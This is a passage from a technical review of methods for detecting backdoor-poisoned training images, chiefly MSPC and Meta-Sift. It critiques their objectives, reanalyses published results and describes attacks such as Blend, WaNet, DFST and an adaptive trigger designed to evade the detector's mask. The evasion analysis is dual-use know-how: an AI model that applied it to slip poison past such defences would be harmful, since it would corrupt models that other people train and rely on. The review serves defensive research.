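Neither objective uses the dataset's labels, which matter only because the network learned from them. *RPP*, a 2026 paper by Lin, Yu and colleagues on poisoning in unbalanced datasets, describes MSPC as minimising the cross-entropy loss of clean samples and maximising that of poisoned ones. That description fits Meta-Sift, from which Pal and colleagues took the idea of a two-level split, but it does not match their equations for MSPC.

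The inner objective is sensitive to the poisoning ratio because it divides the sum by $N$, the size of the whole dataset, rather than by the number of marked images. If the attacker poisons a tenth as many images, their contribution to the sum shrinks to a tenth while the penalty stays the same. A given $\lambda$ therefore gives the penalty more influence over the mask when fewer images are poisoned, and the defender has to set $\lambda$ without knowing the poisoning ratio.

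### The algorithm

Pal and colleagues solve the two problems in turn:

1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Compute the MSPC of every training image with the current mask, and mark the images with a positive score as poisoned.
3. Keep these marks fixed and improve the mask by gradient descent on the inner objective.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new mask.

On CIFAR-10, the alternating procedure runs for four rounds, with ten passes through the data each time the mask is refitted. Five passes are enough on the larger Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet200 datasets. The signs of the scores under the final mask determine which samples are flagged as suspect, and the ranking of those scores is used to compute the AUROC.

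For a fixed mask, step 2 finds an exact minimum over all $2^N$ splits. The score $\ell_i$ of image $i$ then doesn't depend on any indicator, so the outer objective is a sum of separate terms $(1-w_i)\,\ell_i$. Each term equals $\ell_i$ if $w_i=0$ and zero if $w_i=1$. Setting $w_i=1$ when $\ell_i$ is positive and $w_i=0$ when it is negative therefore minimises every term, and so minimises the sum. The minimum is the total of the negative scores.

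A score of exactly zero would not determine the choice. This can happen with an even number of multipliers, for example with five agreements out of ten. Pal and colleagues use eleven because with an odd number, agreements minus disagreements is always odd and so cannot be zero.

The outer step has an exact solution in which every indicator is 0 or 1, so the indicators don't need to be relaxed to values in between. The method instead relaxes the mask, which can then keep part of a pixel's value rather than keep or remove the pixel completely.

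Optimising the mask takes most of the computation. An image that stays marked throughout needs 440 gradient evaluations (four rounds of ten passes with eleven multipliers). If about a quarter of the images are marked and the solver skips the others, the average is roughly 110 per image in the dataset, about as many as cognitive distillation needs.

The first split is poor. With a mask of ones, MSPC differs from SPC only by the shift, so the SPC results at a threshold of 0.5 give a fair idea of where the algorithm starts. The first set of marked images contains about 2,850 poisoned images and 8,500 clean ones for BadNets on CIFAR-10, and is 93% clean for Blend. The first refit of the mask therefore has to preserve the predictions of a mostly clean set. The resulting mask still separates the Blend images almost perfectly, and why it does so is the hardest part of the method to understand.

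### What the alternation ignores

Marking one more image also shifts the mask, which can change the score of every other image. Step 2 ignores this effect. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the mask as a constant in the outer problem, and they call the alternation a compromise.

A hypergradient-based solver would not recover the missing effect either, at least with the current objective. The correction term in the implicit-differentiation formula contains the gradient of the outer objective with respect to the mask. MSPC is flat in the mask almost everywhere, so that gradient and the correction are both zero. To use the mask's dependence on the indicators, one would have to replace the counting score with a smooth one and then find another way to divide the images.

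The alternation is also not guaranteed to converge. An alternating solver cannot cycle when both levels share the same loss, but here step 2 uses the count of agreements while step 3 uses the KL divergence and the penalty, and a change to the mask can improve one while worsening the other. Take two marked images, two classes and one multiplier, and suppose the network gives its predicted class a probability of 1 on both originals. One mask leaves that class with a probability of 0.51 for each image, so both predictions stay the same and the divergences add up to 1.35. Another mask leaves 0.9 for one image and 0.4 for the other. This changes one prediction but lowers the total divergence to 1.02, so gradient descent moves towards the second mask. The image whose prediction changed may drop out of the marked set in the next round, which changes the inner problem again.

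The procedure may still often converge. Pal and colleagues stop after a fixed number of rounds and get useful results, but they mention that masks differ between runs and suspect that there may be no unique best mask.

### Marking no images at all

The alternating method solves the bi-level problem only approximately. A simple check using the published equations shows that the true optimum is not what a defender wants.

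If every indicator is zero, no image counts as poisoned, and the inner objective reduces to the penalty $\lambda\|m\|_1$, which is smallest when the mask is zero everywhere. Every masked image is then completely black and stays black when multiplied by 2 or by 12. The network assigns this black image to some class $b$. Images originally predicted as $b$ therefore keep that prediction at every multiplier and score +1, while all others score −1.

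In the CIFAR-10 example, with 5,000 poisoned images among 50,000, each class has about 4,500 clean members. Suppose $b$ is not the target class, and the network predicts the training labels correctly. About 4,500 images score +1 and 45,500 score −1, and since none is marked, all of them enter the outer objective:

$$4{,}500-45{,}500=-41{,}000$$

By comparison, the split that the defender wants cannot bring the outer objective below −37,980 in the BadNets test. Of the 45,000 clean images, 15.6% had a positive score under the final mask, which leaves 37,980 with a negative one, and no score can be lower than −1. The objective is probably well above that bound. In one BadNets-like run that Pal and colleagues describe, the clean images averaged −0.68, and 45,000 images with this average add up to about −31,000.

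Marking no images therefore gives a lower outer objective than finding the poisoned ones, so a solver that minimised the published objective would not return the intended split.

Marking only the images that the network assigns to $b$ does even better. If the network is confident that black belongs to $b$, the divergence for these images is already low with a black mask, and the penalty leaves little to gain from enlarging the mask. Nearly all the other 45,500 images score −1, for a total close to −45,500. The next outer step marks the same images again, so an alternating solver that reached this split would stay there, with a list of about 4,500 clean images and no poisoned ones.

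Setting $\lambda$ to zero to remove the penalty does not fix the problem, because if no images are marked, every mask is then an inner solution, including the black one. Requiring a minimum number of marked images would exclude the empty split, but choosing that minimum would again involve guessing the poisoning ratio, and the split that marks class $b$ would still be allowed.

The method's success must then come from the path the solver takes. The solver starts with the whole image visible, and the first set of images it flags includes at least some poisoned ones. It then shrinks the mask for a limited number of rounds. Solving the optimisation problem more accurately could therefore well make the detector worse.

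The sums change if the network assigns the black picture to the target class. About 9,500 images then share its prediction, 5,000 of them poisoned, and marking nothing gives only −31,000, about the same as the intended split. Marking everything that the network assigns to the target class gives about −40,500. That split has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 10%, which would be a good result for many detectors, even though the mask has not located anything.

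### Why a shared mask might find the trigger

The usual argument for the method is based on where objects and triggers appear in the image. A frog may sit on the left in one photograph and fill the frame in the next, so a mask that preserves the predictions of many clean images has to keep most of the picture, and it is penalised for everything it keeps. A BadNets patch covers the same 25 pixels in every poisoned image, so a mask of size 25 preserves the predictions for those images as well as a mask of size 1,024.

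Whether the inner problem prefers the patch depends on $\lambda$, and a crude model shows how. Assume that hiding whatever a prediction depends on costs an image a divergence $D$, and that keeping it visible costs nothing. Take the 2,850 poisoned and 8,500 clean images that SPC flags for BadNets, and compare three masks:

| Mask | Penalty | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | $1{,}024\,\lambda$ | 0 |
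| Patch only | $25\,\lambda$ | $0.17\,D$ |
| Black | 0 | $0.23\,D$ |

The patch scores better than the whole picture if $\lambda$ is above about $0.00017\,D$, and better than the black mask if $\lambda$ is below about $0.0023\,D$. Between these limits, which differ by a factor of 13, the mask keeps the trigger and gives up the clean images, even though clean images make up three quarters of the marked set.

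If the attacker poisons only 150 images and SPC flags the same shares of poisoned and clean images as before, the first marked set contains about 85 poisoned images and some 9,400 clean ones. The upper limit on $\lambda$ then drops to $0.00007\,D$, below the lower limit of $0.00019\,D$, so no value of $\lambda$ makes the patch the preferred mask. In practice there are many more possible masks than these three, but the model suggests that the method should work poorly at low poisoning ratios.

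Adaptive-Blend is hard to reconcile with this account. It uses 150 relabelled images, and SPC flags 4% of them, about six, along with some 9,000 clean images. Six images can hardly influence the mask, yet Pal and colleagues find 90% of the poisoned images. The shift by $\tau$ may make the first split better than SPC's, but it would have to be much better to explain this result.

The argument from location also predicts that MSPC will fail on triggers without a fixed place, but the results are mixed. ISSBA uses a steganographic technique to hide a different pattern in each image, so no single region contains the trigger. Lin and colleagues tested MSPC against ISSBA on CIFAR-10 and got a TPR of 89.5% and an FPR of 15.5%. Hou and colleagues ran the public MSPC code on BATT, an attack whose trigger is a transformation of the whole image, such as a rotation, and it detected 99% of the poisoned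 images.

WaNet fits the prediction better. Hou and colleagues trained it in its original form, which forces the network to learn the warp itself, and MSPC's TPR fell to 55%, with an AUROC of 0.75. Pal and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.93 against the plain version, where the network relies on pixel-level artefacts. A mask can apparently keep enough of these artefacts. A change of style such as DFST's has no location either, and MSPC performed worst against DFST in Pal and colleagues' tests.

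So location explains only some of the results. The others may be partly due to how models classify clean images that are mostly black. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs. As they removed more of the picture, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the image gone, the predictions had little to do with what was still visible, even when the missing parts were the least important.

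This mostly helps MSPC, because a mask does not have to hide the frog very precisely for the prediction "frog" to disappear. But the model still assigns each masked clean image to some class, and images that already belonged to that class keep their prediction and look poisoned. If heavily masked images are all assigned to one class, the FPR cannot be much below one divided by the number of classes, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 0.5% for a dataset with 200 classes. The published rates are close to these values, at 10% to 16% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% to 0.6% on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet200, which have 200 classes each. If the clean images that keep their prediction score as high as the poisoned ones, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed about 0.95.

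Some of the detections may also have a simpler explanation. If the network happens to assign masked images to the target class, every poisoned image keeps its prediction under almost any small mask, with or without its trigger. MSPC would then flag whatever the network assigns to the target class. That would explain how six Adaptive-Blend images could be enough, and why a different hidden pattern in every ISSBA image did no great harm. This is plausible for CIFAR-10, where poisoning 10% of the images makes the target class about twice as large as any other and may bias the network towards it. In one example from Pal and colleagues, masking moves a clean picture of a cat into class 1, the target class.

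In the ImageNet example, however, the mask must be keeping something specific to the trigger, because a clean image that the network had assigned to class 1 moves to class 4 under the mask, while a BadNets image stays in class 1. The pictures for patch attacks also show masks concentrated on the patch. Both effects may occur, to different degrees in different runs. A breakdown of the false positives by class, together with the class that the network gives to a black image, would show how much of the detection depends on the trigger.

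When Jain and colleagues trained the ResNet with half the patches randomly blacked out, it kept its predictions much better on masked images. Some common data augmentations do something similar. Pal and colleagues trained without any augmentation because it can weaken the attack. If a defender reuses a network trained with masking-like augmentation, clean images may keep their predictions under the mask, which would raise the FPR.

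## Mask-aware scaled prediction consistency: test results and failures

Pal and colleagues tested MSPC on CIFAR-10, on Tiny ImageNet (100,000 small photographs in 200 classes) and on ImageNet200, a 200-class subset of the full-size ImageNet photographs. They trained ResNet-18 networks without data augmentation. The attacker poisoned 10% of the data in every attack except Adaptive-Blend, which used 0.3%. Most figures are averages over three runs.

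CIFAR-10 was tested with eight attacks, more than any other dataset. One of them, TUAP, is a clean-label attack that adds the same faint perturbation to images of the target class and then stamps a patch on them. For TUAP and the label-consistent attack, the 10% poisoning rate is probably a share of the target class. If it were a share of the whole training set, all 5,000 images of that class would be poisoned, and the network would hardly recognise ordinary images of it. But the network poisoned by the label-consistent attack had an accuracy of 89%, as good as the others.

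### Ranking the images

The comparison included plain SPC and three other detectors. STRIP overlays each image with 100 clean ones in turn and measures how much the predictions vary, because a strong trigger keeps its label whatever the image is mixed with. ABL looks for images that the network learns unusually fast. SD-FCT measures how far an image's features move when the image is rotated or distorted. Of these, only STRIP needs clean images. The AUROCs on CIFAR-10 were:

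| Attack | MSPC | SPC | STRIP | ABL | SD-FCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.951 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.897 | 1.000 |
| Blend | 0.953 | 0.503 | 0.996 | 0.934 | 0.956 |
| Label-consistent | 0.954 | 0.925 | 0.989 | 0.697 | 0.542 |
| TUAP | 0.928 | 0.813 | 0.986 | 0.772 | 0.692 |
| Trojan | 0.955 | 0.769 | 0.995 | 0.907 | 0.861 |
| WaNet | 0.933 | 0.726 | 0.896 | 0.844 | 0.412 |
| DFST | 0.575 | 0.352 | 0.768 | 0.848 | 0.886 |
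| Adaptive-Blend | 0.905 | 0.331 | 0.138 | 0.452 | 0.423 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.656 | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.721 |

MSPC has the best average, but its lead over STRIP comes from one attack, Adaptive-Blend. STRIP did better on six of the eight attacks, and without Adaptive-Blend it would average 0.947 against 0.893 for MSPC. Adaptive-Blend is still a serious test, and every other detector in the table did worse than chance at ranking its poisoned images. A defender who has 100 clean images and doesn't expect Adaptive-Blend would be better off with STRIP.

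Pal and colleagues tested fewer attacks on the larger datasets, and MSPC did better there. Its AUROC averaged 0.996 on Tiny ImageNet, about the same as STRIP's 0.997, and 0.991 on ImageNet200, where STRIP averaged 0.930. Plain SPC averaged 0.894 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.799 on ImageNet200.

### From scores to flagged images

The method's main attraction is its built-in threshold of zero, but the AUROC does not measure how well that threshold works. The next table gives the TPR and FPR at that threshold, along with the results after Pal and colleagues deleted the flagged images and trained a new network on the rest.

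| Dataset and attack | TPR | FPR | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 100% | 15.6% | 88.4% | 81.4% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 99.9% | 10.4% | 88.3% | 79.3% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 99.6% | 14.3% | 89.4% | 83.1% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 100% | 10.2% | 88.6% | 79.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 87.9% | 11.3% | 88.2% | 79.4% | 32.9% |
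| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 100% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 0.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Blend | 97.9% | 0.6% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet200, BadNets | 100% | 0.6% | 62.4% | 62.4% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet200, Blend | 93.5% | 0.3% | 62.0% | 62.6% | 89.3% |

At these rates, the method flags all 5,000 poisoned images and about 7,000 of the 45,000 clean ones for BadNets on CIFAR-10, so most of its flags are wrong. For the same attack on Tiny ImageNet, it flags 10,000 poisoned images and only about 540 clean ones, a precision of 95%.

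On CIFAR-10, the method detected Adaptive-Blend, which is not in the retraining test, with a TPR of 90.4% and an FPR of 12%. It flagged about 136 of the 150 relabelled images, along with nearly 6,000 clean ones, so someone checking by hand would have to look at about 45 flagged images for every poisoned one. The method therefore detects an attack on which competing methods fail, but its list of flagged images is useful mainly for deletion.

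### A whole class among the false flags

Deleting the flagged images from CIFAR-10 also lowers accuracy, by six to nine percentage points. With the Blend attack, the method deleted about a tenth of the clean images and accuracy fell by nine points. This is odd, because deleting a random tenth would have left most of every class in place and lowered accuracy far less.

The drop in accuracy makes sense if nearly all the deleted images came from one class. A network with no training examples of a class misclassifies all of that class's test images, which make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set. Taking a tenth off the original accuracies gives 79.5% for Blend, 79.8% for Trojan and 79.4% for WaNet. The retrained networks scored 79.3%, 79.6% and 79.4%, respectively.

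The pattern is consistent with the network assigning all heavily masked images to one class, which would make that class's own images look poisoned. The FPRs for Blend and Trojan, 10.4% and 10.2%, are close to the share of one class in ten and varied little between runs. For four of the attacks, MSPC's AUROC was between 0.951 and 0.955, about the highest a detector with this fault can reach.

In the three Trojan runs, MSPC seems to have flagged everything the network assigned to the target class, poisoned or not. After retraining, the attack success rate was 0.00% in all three. The target was class 1, which is cars in CIFAR-10's usual numbering, and even a network trained on clean data mistakes a few trucks for cars. A network that never makes this mistake has probably seen hardly any images labelled as cars.

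This evidence is indirect, since Pal and colleagues do not break down the false flags by class. It also applies less well to BadNets, whose FPR of 15.6% is more than one class can account for. On the 200-class datasets, losing a class would remove about half a percent of the correct predictions, too little to notice. But if the explanation is right, much of the success on CIFAR-10 depends on which class the network happens to assign to a mostly black picture.

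Such a result would still help a defender, because an entire class on the list of flagged images gives away the likely target label.

### Poison that survives the cleaning

Pal and colleagues write that retraining brings the attack success rate below 0.52% for most attacks, but only four of the nine rows in their results are at or below that figure. They do not recommend retraining and use it only to show the effect of finding the poisoned images.

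The worst case is Blend on ImageNet200. MSPC found 93.5% of the poisoned images, yet the attack still succeeded on 89% of triggered test images after retraining, with little difference between runs. Out of every 1,000 training images, 100 were poisoned and 6.5 of those remained, together with about 897 clean ones. The poisoned share of the cleaned dataset was therefore

$$\frac{6.5}{6.5+897}\approx 0.7\%$$

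That is about 1,700 poisoned images, at roughly 1,300 images per class. This result would have satisfied an attacker who started with a poisoning ratio of 0.7%.

To catch most of the missed images with a looser threshold, a defender would also have to delete a large part of the clean data. Given the AUROC of 0.984 and the two rates, the missed images score higher than only about three quarters of the clean ones on average. The defender would also have to choose the threshold, a choice MSPC is supposed to make unnecessary.

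Blend on Tiny ImageNet left about 210 poisoned images out of 10,000, and the attack succeeded 32% of the time, with a standard deviation just as large. The WaNet average on CIFAR-10 is even less typical of any single run. Its attack success rate after retraining was 32.9% with a standard deviation of 46.6 points, which would fit two runs near zero and one near 99%. The detection rates likewise fit two runs with a TPR close to 100% and one at about 64%, in which MSPC would have missed some 1,800 images. A defender has only one dataset and usually runs the method once, so a failure in one run out of three matters more than the average suggests.

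### Blend and the poor first guess

MSPC ends with a TPR of 99.9% for Blend on CIFAR-10, although only about 7% of the images that SPC flags are poisoned, a lower share than in the whole dataset. This might suggest that the alternating procedure can find the poisoned images even when it starts from a guess worse than a random draw.

However, the first step of MSPC differs from SPC in that it subtracts 0.1 from every pixel before brightening, which can matter a lot for a faint overlay. Suppose a dark area of the original image has a brightness of 0.1. Blend changes it to $0.08+0.2t$, where $t$ is the pattern's value at that pixel. At ×12 without the subtraction, the area turns white wherever $t$ is above 0.02, so almost none of the pattern is left. With the subtraction, the brightness at ×12 is $2.4t-0.24$. Pixels with $t$ below 0.1 are black, those above about 0.52 are white, and the rest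 are grey, so the pattern is still visible.

This works only in dark parts of the picture, and it preserves dark objects in clean images too. The first set of flagged images could therefore be much better than SPC's or hardly better at all. Pal and colleagues give detection results only for the final mask. Measuring the TPR and FPR with a mask of ones and the subtraction switched on would show how much the alternation contributes to detection.

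On CIFAR-10, the AUROC stayed above 0.9 for most attacks and most values of $\tau$, the size of the subtraction. A defender therefore does not need to get $\tau$ exactly right, which is important because they could not tune it without knowing which images are poisoned.

### The failure on DFST

Against DFST, which changes the style of the whole picture, MSPC had an average AUROC of 0.575, barely better than guessing. Pal and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible limitation and call for more work on such attacks. They publish no TPR, FPR or retraining results for DFST.

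The standard deviation of 0.175 is so large that at least one of the three runs must have had an AUROC below 0.5. Two runs at 0.45 and one at 0.82 would produce the published figures. A detector that flags one clean class and none of the poisoned images would score exactly 0.45, so the method may have settled on the wrong class in some runs, but the published averages are not enough to confirm this.

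ABL and SD-FCT, which like MSPC need no clean data, detected DFST's poisoned images with AUROCs of 0.848 and 0.886. Cognitive distillation reached 0.890 in tests by its inventors, who also supplied the poisoned images that Pal and colleagues used. It fits a separate mask to each image, so it can locate a sunrise tint wherever it appears in that image, whereas MSPC has to use the same mask for all images. The two tests differed in other ways, including the poisoning ratio, but the comparison suggests that the shared mask is MSPC's weak point.

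### Less poison and another kind of network

With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned instead of 10%, the method still found nearly all the BadNets, Trojan and label-consistent images. The TPR fell from 99.9% to 83.1% for Blend and from 99.0% to 85.9% for TUAP, and results for both attacks varied widely between runs. Missing 17% of the Blend images leaves about 420 of them in the dataset. One would expect such a drop because the penalty on the mask in the inner problem counts for more as the number of poisoned images shrinks.

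The WaNet result instead rose from 87.9% to 99.9% at the lower poisoning ratio. The 87.9% is probably due to the one bad run, so the rise doesn't indicate that the method works better with less poison. At the lower ratio, the FPRs for WaNet and Trojan were 10.1% and 10.0%, again almost exactly one class's share of the data.

Pal and colleagues also tested the method on a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They fine-tuned a pretrained one on data poisoned with BadNets. The method's AUROC was 0.980 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.998 on the two larger datasets, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 for SPC. The method is evidently not limited to ResNets, although this test covered only BadNets, the easiest of the attacks.

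### An attacker who knows the method

An attacker who knows how MSPC works might design a trigger to evade it. Pal and colleagues simulated such an attacker, who has a backdoored network and the finished mask but cannot interfere with the victim's training. The attacker adjusts the trigger so that the network's predictions for masked and brightened images no longer match those for the originals.

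The adjustment worked against the existing network and mask. The average MSPC of the poisoned images fell from 0.99 to −0.72, slightly below the clean average of −0.68, and the backdoor still succeeded every time. But a defender trains a new network on the poisoned data and fits a new mask to it. When Pal and colleagues did this with the new trigger in 10% of the images, the AUROC rose back to 0.955. Their reported standard deviation of 0.333 must be a mistake. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so three AUROCs with that average cannot have a standard deviation above 0.08.

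They suggest that the trigger's evasive effect may not carry over to a newly trained network, or that there may be more than one good mask, so a trigger that evades one won't necessarily evade another. A less flattering possibility is that the detector flags the whole target class, which would again give an AUROC close to the observed 0.955. The design of the trigger would then make little difference.

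The test covers one type of attack, with a single attempt against one network and one mask. A more persistent attacker could train several networks and look for a trigger that evades the method on all of them. Such attackers have broken many defences that passed a first adaptive test, so this result is weak evidence of robustness.

### Tests by other groups

Two other groups have run MSPC on CIFAR-10, both as a competitor to a detector of their own. Hou and colleagues used the published code with its default settings. Lin and colleagues say that they used official code where it existed, with the recommended settings. For the attacks that Pal and colleagues also tested, the TPR and FPR were:

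| Attack | Pal and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% / 15.6% | 100% / 14.4% | 92.2% / 22.7% |
| Blend | 99.9% / 10.4% | not tested | 94.8% / 12.4% |
| Trojan | 100% / 10.2% | not tested | 66.7% / 16.0% |
| WaNet | 87.9% / 11.3% | 55.1% / 18.6% | 94.9% / 8.4% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 90.4% / 12.0% | not tested | 84.4% / 18.5% |

Hou and colleagues reproduced the BadNets result closely, with an AUROC of 0.980 that was higher than the original. They suspect their figure for WaNet is so low because they tested the attack in its noise mode, which adds randomly warped images with correct labels to the training data. Pal and colleagues left this step out.

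Lin and colleagues mostly got somewhat worse results, and much worse ones for Trojan, where MSPC missed a third of the poisoned images. Across the ten attacks they tried, the TPR averaged 86% and the FPR 19%. They trained their networks with random cropping and flipping, which may have helped clean images keep their predictions under the mask. Pal and colleagues had avoided this augmentation, but the networks and attack settings also differed, and nobody has varied the augmentation alone. Most people who train image classifiers use augmentation, so Lin and colleagues' numbers may be closer to what a defender would get.

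Unequal class sizes are a greater problem for MSPC. Lin and colleagues kept one class of CIFAR-10 large and shrank the other nine, then relabelled poisoned images from the small classes as members of the large one. MSPC found 89.6% of the BadNets images when the large class was ten times the size of the others, 23.4% at 100 times and 10.6% at 200 times. Detection rates fell similarly for several other detectors in this test.

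These last results also show that the whole-class explanation does not apply in every case. At a ratio of 200 to 1, the target class makes up about 96% of the dataset, so flagging all of it would mean flagging nearly every image. MSPC flagged only 2.8% of the clean images. The network must have been assigning masked images to some other class, so MSPC could find the poisoned images only by keeping the trigger visible, and it missed nine out of ten of them.

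More recent work suggests that a defender without clean data gives up some detection accuracy. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use 30 clean images per class to reconstruct each training image's features, then look for a deviation that many images of a class share. They do not test MSPC. Averaged over the attacks they tried, their detector found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on each of three datasets, with an FPR below 2%. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, an FPR of 2% would mean flagging 900 clean images by mistake, whereas MSPC flags between 4,600 and 7,000.

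## Meta-Sift: finding a clean subset by training on one part and testing on the other

SCR needs 30 clean images per class, but a defender who scraped or bought the whole dataset has no trusted source for them and must find them among the suspect images. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this. It picks a small subset, typically 1,000 images out of 50,000, that should contain no poisoned samples, without deciding which of the others are poisoned. The subset can then serve as the base set for a detector such as ASSET or for a defence that repairs the model.

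### How much a few poisoned images matter

If 5% of a dataset is poisoned, 100 images drawn at random contain five poisoned ones on average, and the chance of drawing none is about 0.6%. To see how much this matters, Zeng and colleagues slipped poisoned samples into the base sets of five defences:

| Defence | Measure | Clean base set | Poisoned samples slipped in | Contaminated base set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
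| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD | AUROC | 0.999 | 10 in 1,000 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success after repair | 18.8% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | Attack success after repair | 12.6% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.8% |
| MW-Net | Accuracy | 91.2% | 20 in 100 | 81.8% |

The frequency detector checks an image's frequency spectrum for traces of a trigger. One poisoned image among its 100 reference images made it miss nearly all the other poisoned images. MNTD predicts whether a whole network has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, used here for repair, and I-BAU both paste a reconstructed trigger onto some of the base images and fine-tune the network until it no longer links the trigger to the target label. I-BAU pastes the trigger onto fewer images, so a few poisoned ones can outweigh them. MW-Net, which trains a classifier on data with many wrong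 labels, tolerated contamination best.

The frequency detector's collapse is probably an extreme case. In a later test, Zeng and colleagues gave it random base sets from data in which 5% of the images were poisoned. Each set should contain about five poisoned images, yet the detector still caught 45% of the BadNets images. Over five attacks, it caught between 0.2% and 53% of poisoned images with random base sets, compared with 89% to 100% with clean ones. Missing about half the poisoned images or more still makes the detector of little use.

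### Checking by hand

The obvious way to get a clean base set is to have people look at the images. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 workers from three data-labelling companies and prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each containing 100 poisoned images from a different attack. Three workers checked each set, and nobody checked more than one. They saw every image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

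The workers missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attacker changed only the label, and about 11% when the attacker changed both image and label. In clean-label attacks, where the attacker alters the image but keeps its correct label, they missed over 86%. They also flagged 9% of the clean images. Flagging 9% of images at random would have missed 91% of the poison, so the workers did hardly better than guessing on clean-label attacks.

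Even missing 11% of the poisoned images is too much for a base set. If 100 of 1,000 images were poisoned, about 11 poisoned and 818 clean images would pass inspection, so 1.3% of the images that passed would be poisoned. A base set of 1,000 such images would contain about 13 poisoned ones, more than the eight that made I-BAU's repair fail. People might do better on sharper pictures, but Zeng and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide.

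A defender can also take a detector that needs no clean data and keep the samples it scores as least suspicious. Zeng and colleagues tried five such rankings. They divided the share of poisoned samples in each selection by the share in a random selection, so 0% is perfect and 100% is no better than chance. Each ranking did worse than chance against at least one attack. One of them compares each image with a reconstructed typical member of its class. Against the Narcissus attack, every image it picked from the target class was poisoned.

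### The split as a bi-level problem

Meta-Sift relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean data will do badly on poisoned data. It has never seen the trigger, and if the attacker changed the labels, its predictions will contradict them. The defender therefore looks for the split of the dataset for which training on one part and testing on the other gives the highest loss:

$$\max_{B}\;\sum_{i\notin B}L\big(\theta^*(B),z_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(B)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{j\in B}L(\theta,z_j)$$

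$B$ is the part chosen for training, $z_i$ is an image with its label, $\theta$ is the weights of a classifier, and $L$ is its classification loss. The inner problem trains the classifier on $B$. The outer problem chooses $B$ to maximise this classifier's total loss on the rest of the data.

Two constraints go with it. If $B_k$ is the chosen part of class $k$, $|D|$ the size of the dataset and $\varepsilon$ an upper limit on the poisoning ratio, then

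$$|B_1|=\dots=|B_K|,\qquad |B_1|+\dots+|B_K|\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,|D|$$

Without the first constraint, the defender could get a huge loss by holding out a whole class, which the classifier would then never have seen. The second constraint keeps the training part large. Zeng and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5, which assumes only that poisoned samples are the minority. The outer objective is a sum of losses that are never negative, so the defender generally maximises it by holding out as many samples as the limit allows. The ideal training part is then half the dataset, even if only a tenth of the dataset is poisoned. This is acceptable because the defender wants only some of the clean samples.

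A small example shows how the formulation works and why the size limit matters. Four samples have the values 1, 1, 1 and 5, and the 5 is poisoned. The model predicts the mean of its training samples, and the loss is half the squared error.

| Held out | Model's prediction | Loss on the held-out samples |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 | 1 | 8 |
| One 1 | 2.33 | 0.89 |
| Two 1s | 3 | 4 |
| Three 1s | 5 | 24 |

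If the defender holds out a single sample, the 5 is the right choice. With at least half the samples in training, the highest loss is still 8. Without that minimum, the best split trains on the 5 alone and holds out all three 1s. Loss is just as high when a model trains on poison and is tested on clean data as in the reverse case, so the defender can tell the two apart only by assuming that most samples are clean.

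The basic idea is weaker for clean-label attacks, because a model trained on clean data may easily classify their poisoned images. Narcissus is probably the hardest case. Selecting the images closest to a typical class member yielded only Narcissus images, which suggests that this trigger makes an image look more like its class. An attack does not have to raise the loss, even if it shifts the data away from the clean distribution, as Zeng and colleagues argue every attack does.

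### From a choice to a weight

Zeng and colleagues relax the choice, so each sample gets an indicator $v_i$ between 0 and 1, where 1 puts it fully in the training part. A high value means clean, the reverse of the convention in MSPC. The outer objective becomes

$$f(v)=\sum_i(1-v_i)\,L_i\big(\theta^*(v)\big)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss of sample $i$ and $\theta^*(v)$ minimises the weighted training loss $\sum_i v_iL_i(\theta)$. Its hypergradient has a direct and an indirect part:

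$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i}=-L_i(\theta^*)+\sum_j(1-v_j)\,\frac{\partial L_j(\theta^*)}{\partial v_i}$$

The direct part accounts for the fact that lowering a sample's weight adds more of its loss to the test. The indirect part accounts for the resulting change in the model, which affects the loss of all the samples already held out.

If every weight starts at one, every factor $1-v_j$ is zero and the indirect part vanishes. Only $-L_i$ remains, so an uphill step lowers each weight in proportion to its sample's loss. In the example, the model predicts 2, each 1 has a loss of 0.5 and the 5 has a loss of 4.5. A step of size 0.1 reduces the weights of the 1s to 0.95 and that of the 5 to 0.55. At this point, the method simply treats high-loss samples as suspicious.

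The indirect part takes effect in the next step, where the weighted mean is 1.65 and the loss is 0.21 for each 1 and 5.62 for the 5. For a 1, the direct part of the gradient is −0.21 and the indirect part is +0.27. These add up to +0.06, so the weights of the 1s start to rise again, because more weight on them moves the model further from the 5. For the 5, the two parts are −5.62 and −1.39, so its weight keeps falling. The hypergradient therefore gives a reason to move some samples back into training, which a ranking by loss does not.

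### A small network that assigns the weights

A dataset of 50,000 images would need 50,000 indicators. Meta-Sift replaces them with a small network $S$, which takes the loss of a sample as its only input and returns a weight between 0 and 1:

$$v_i=S(L_i(\theta);\psi)$$

The network has one hidden layer of 100 units, so it has only about 300 parameters $\psi$. The outer problem is now to find these parameters.

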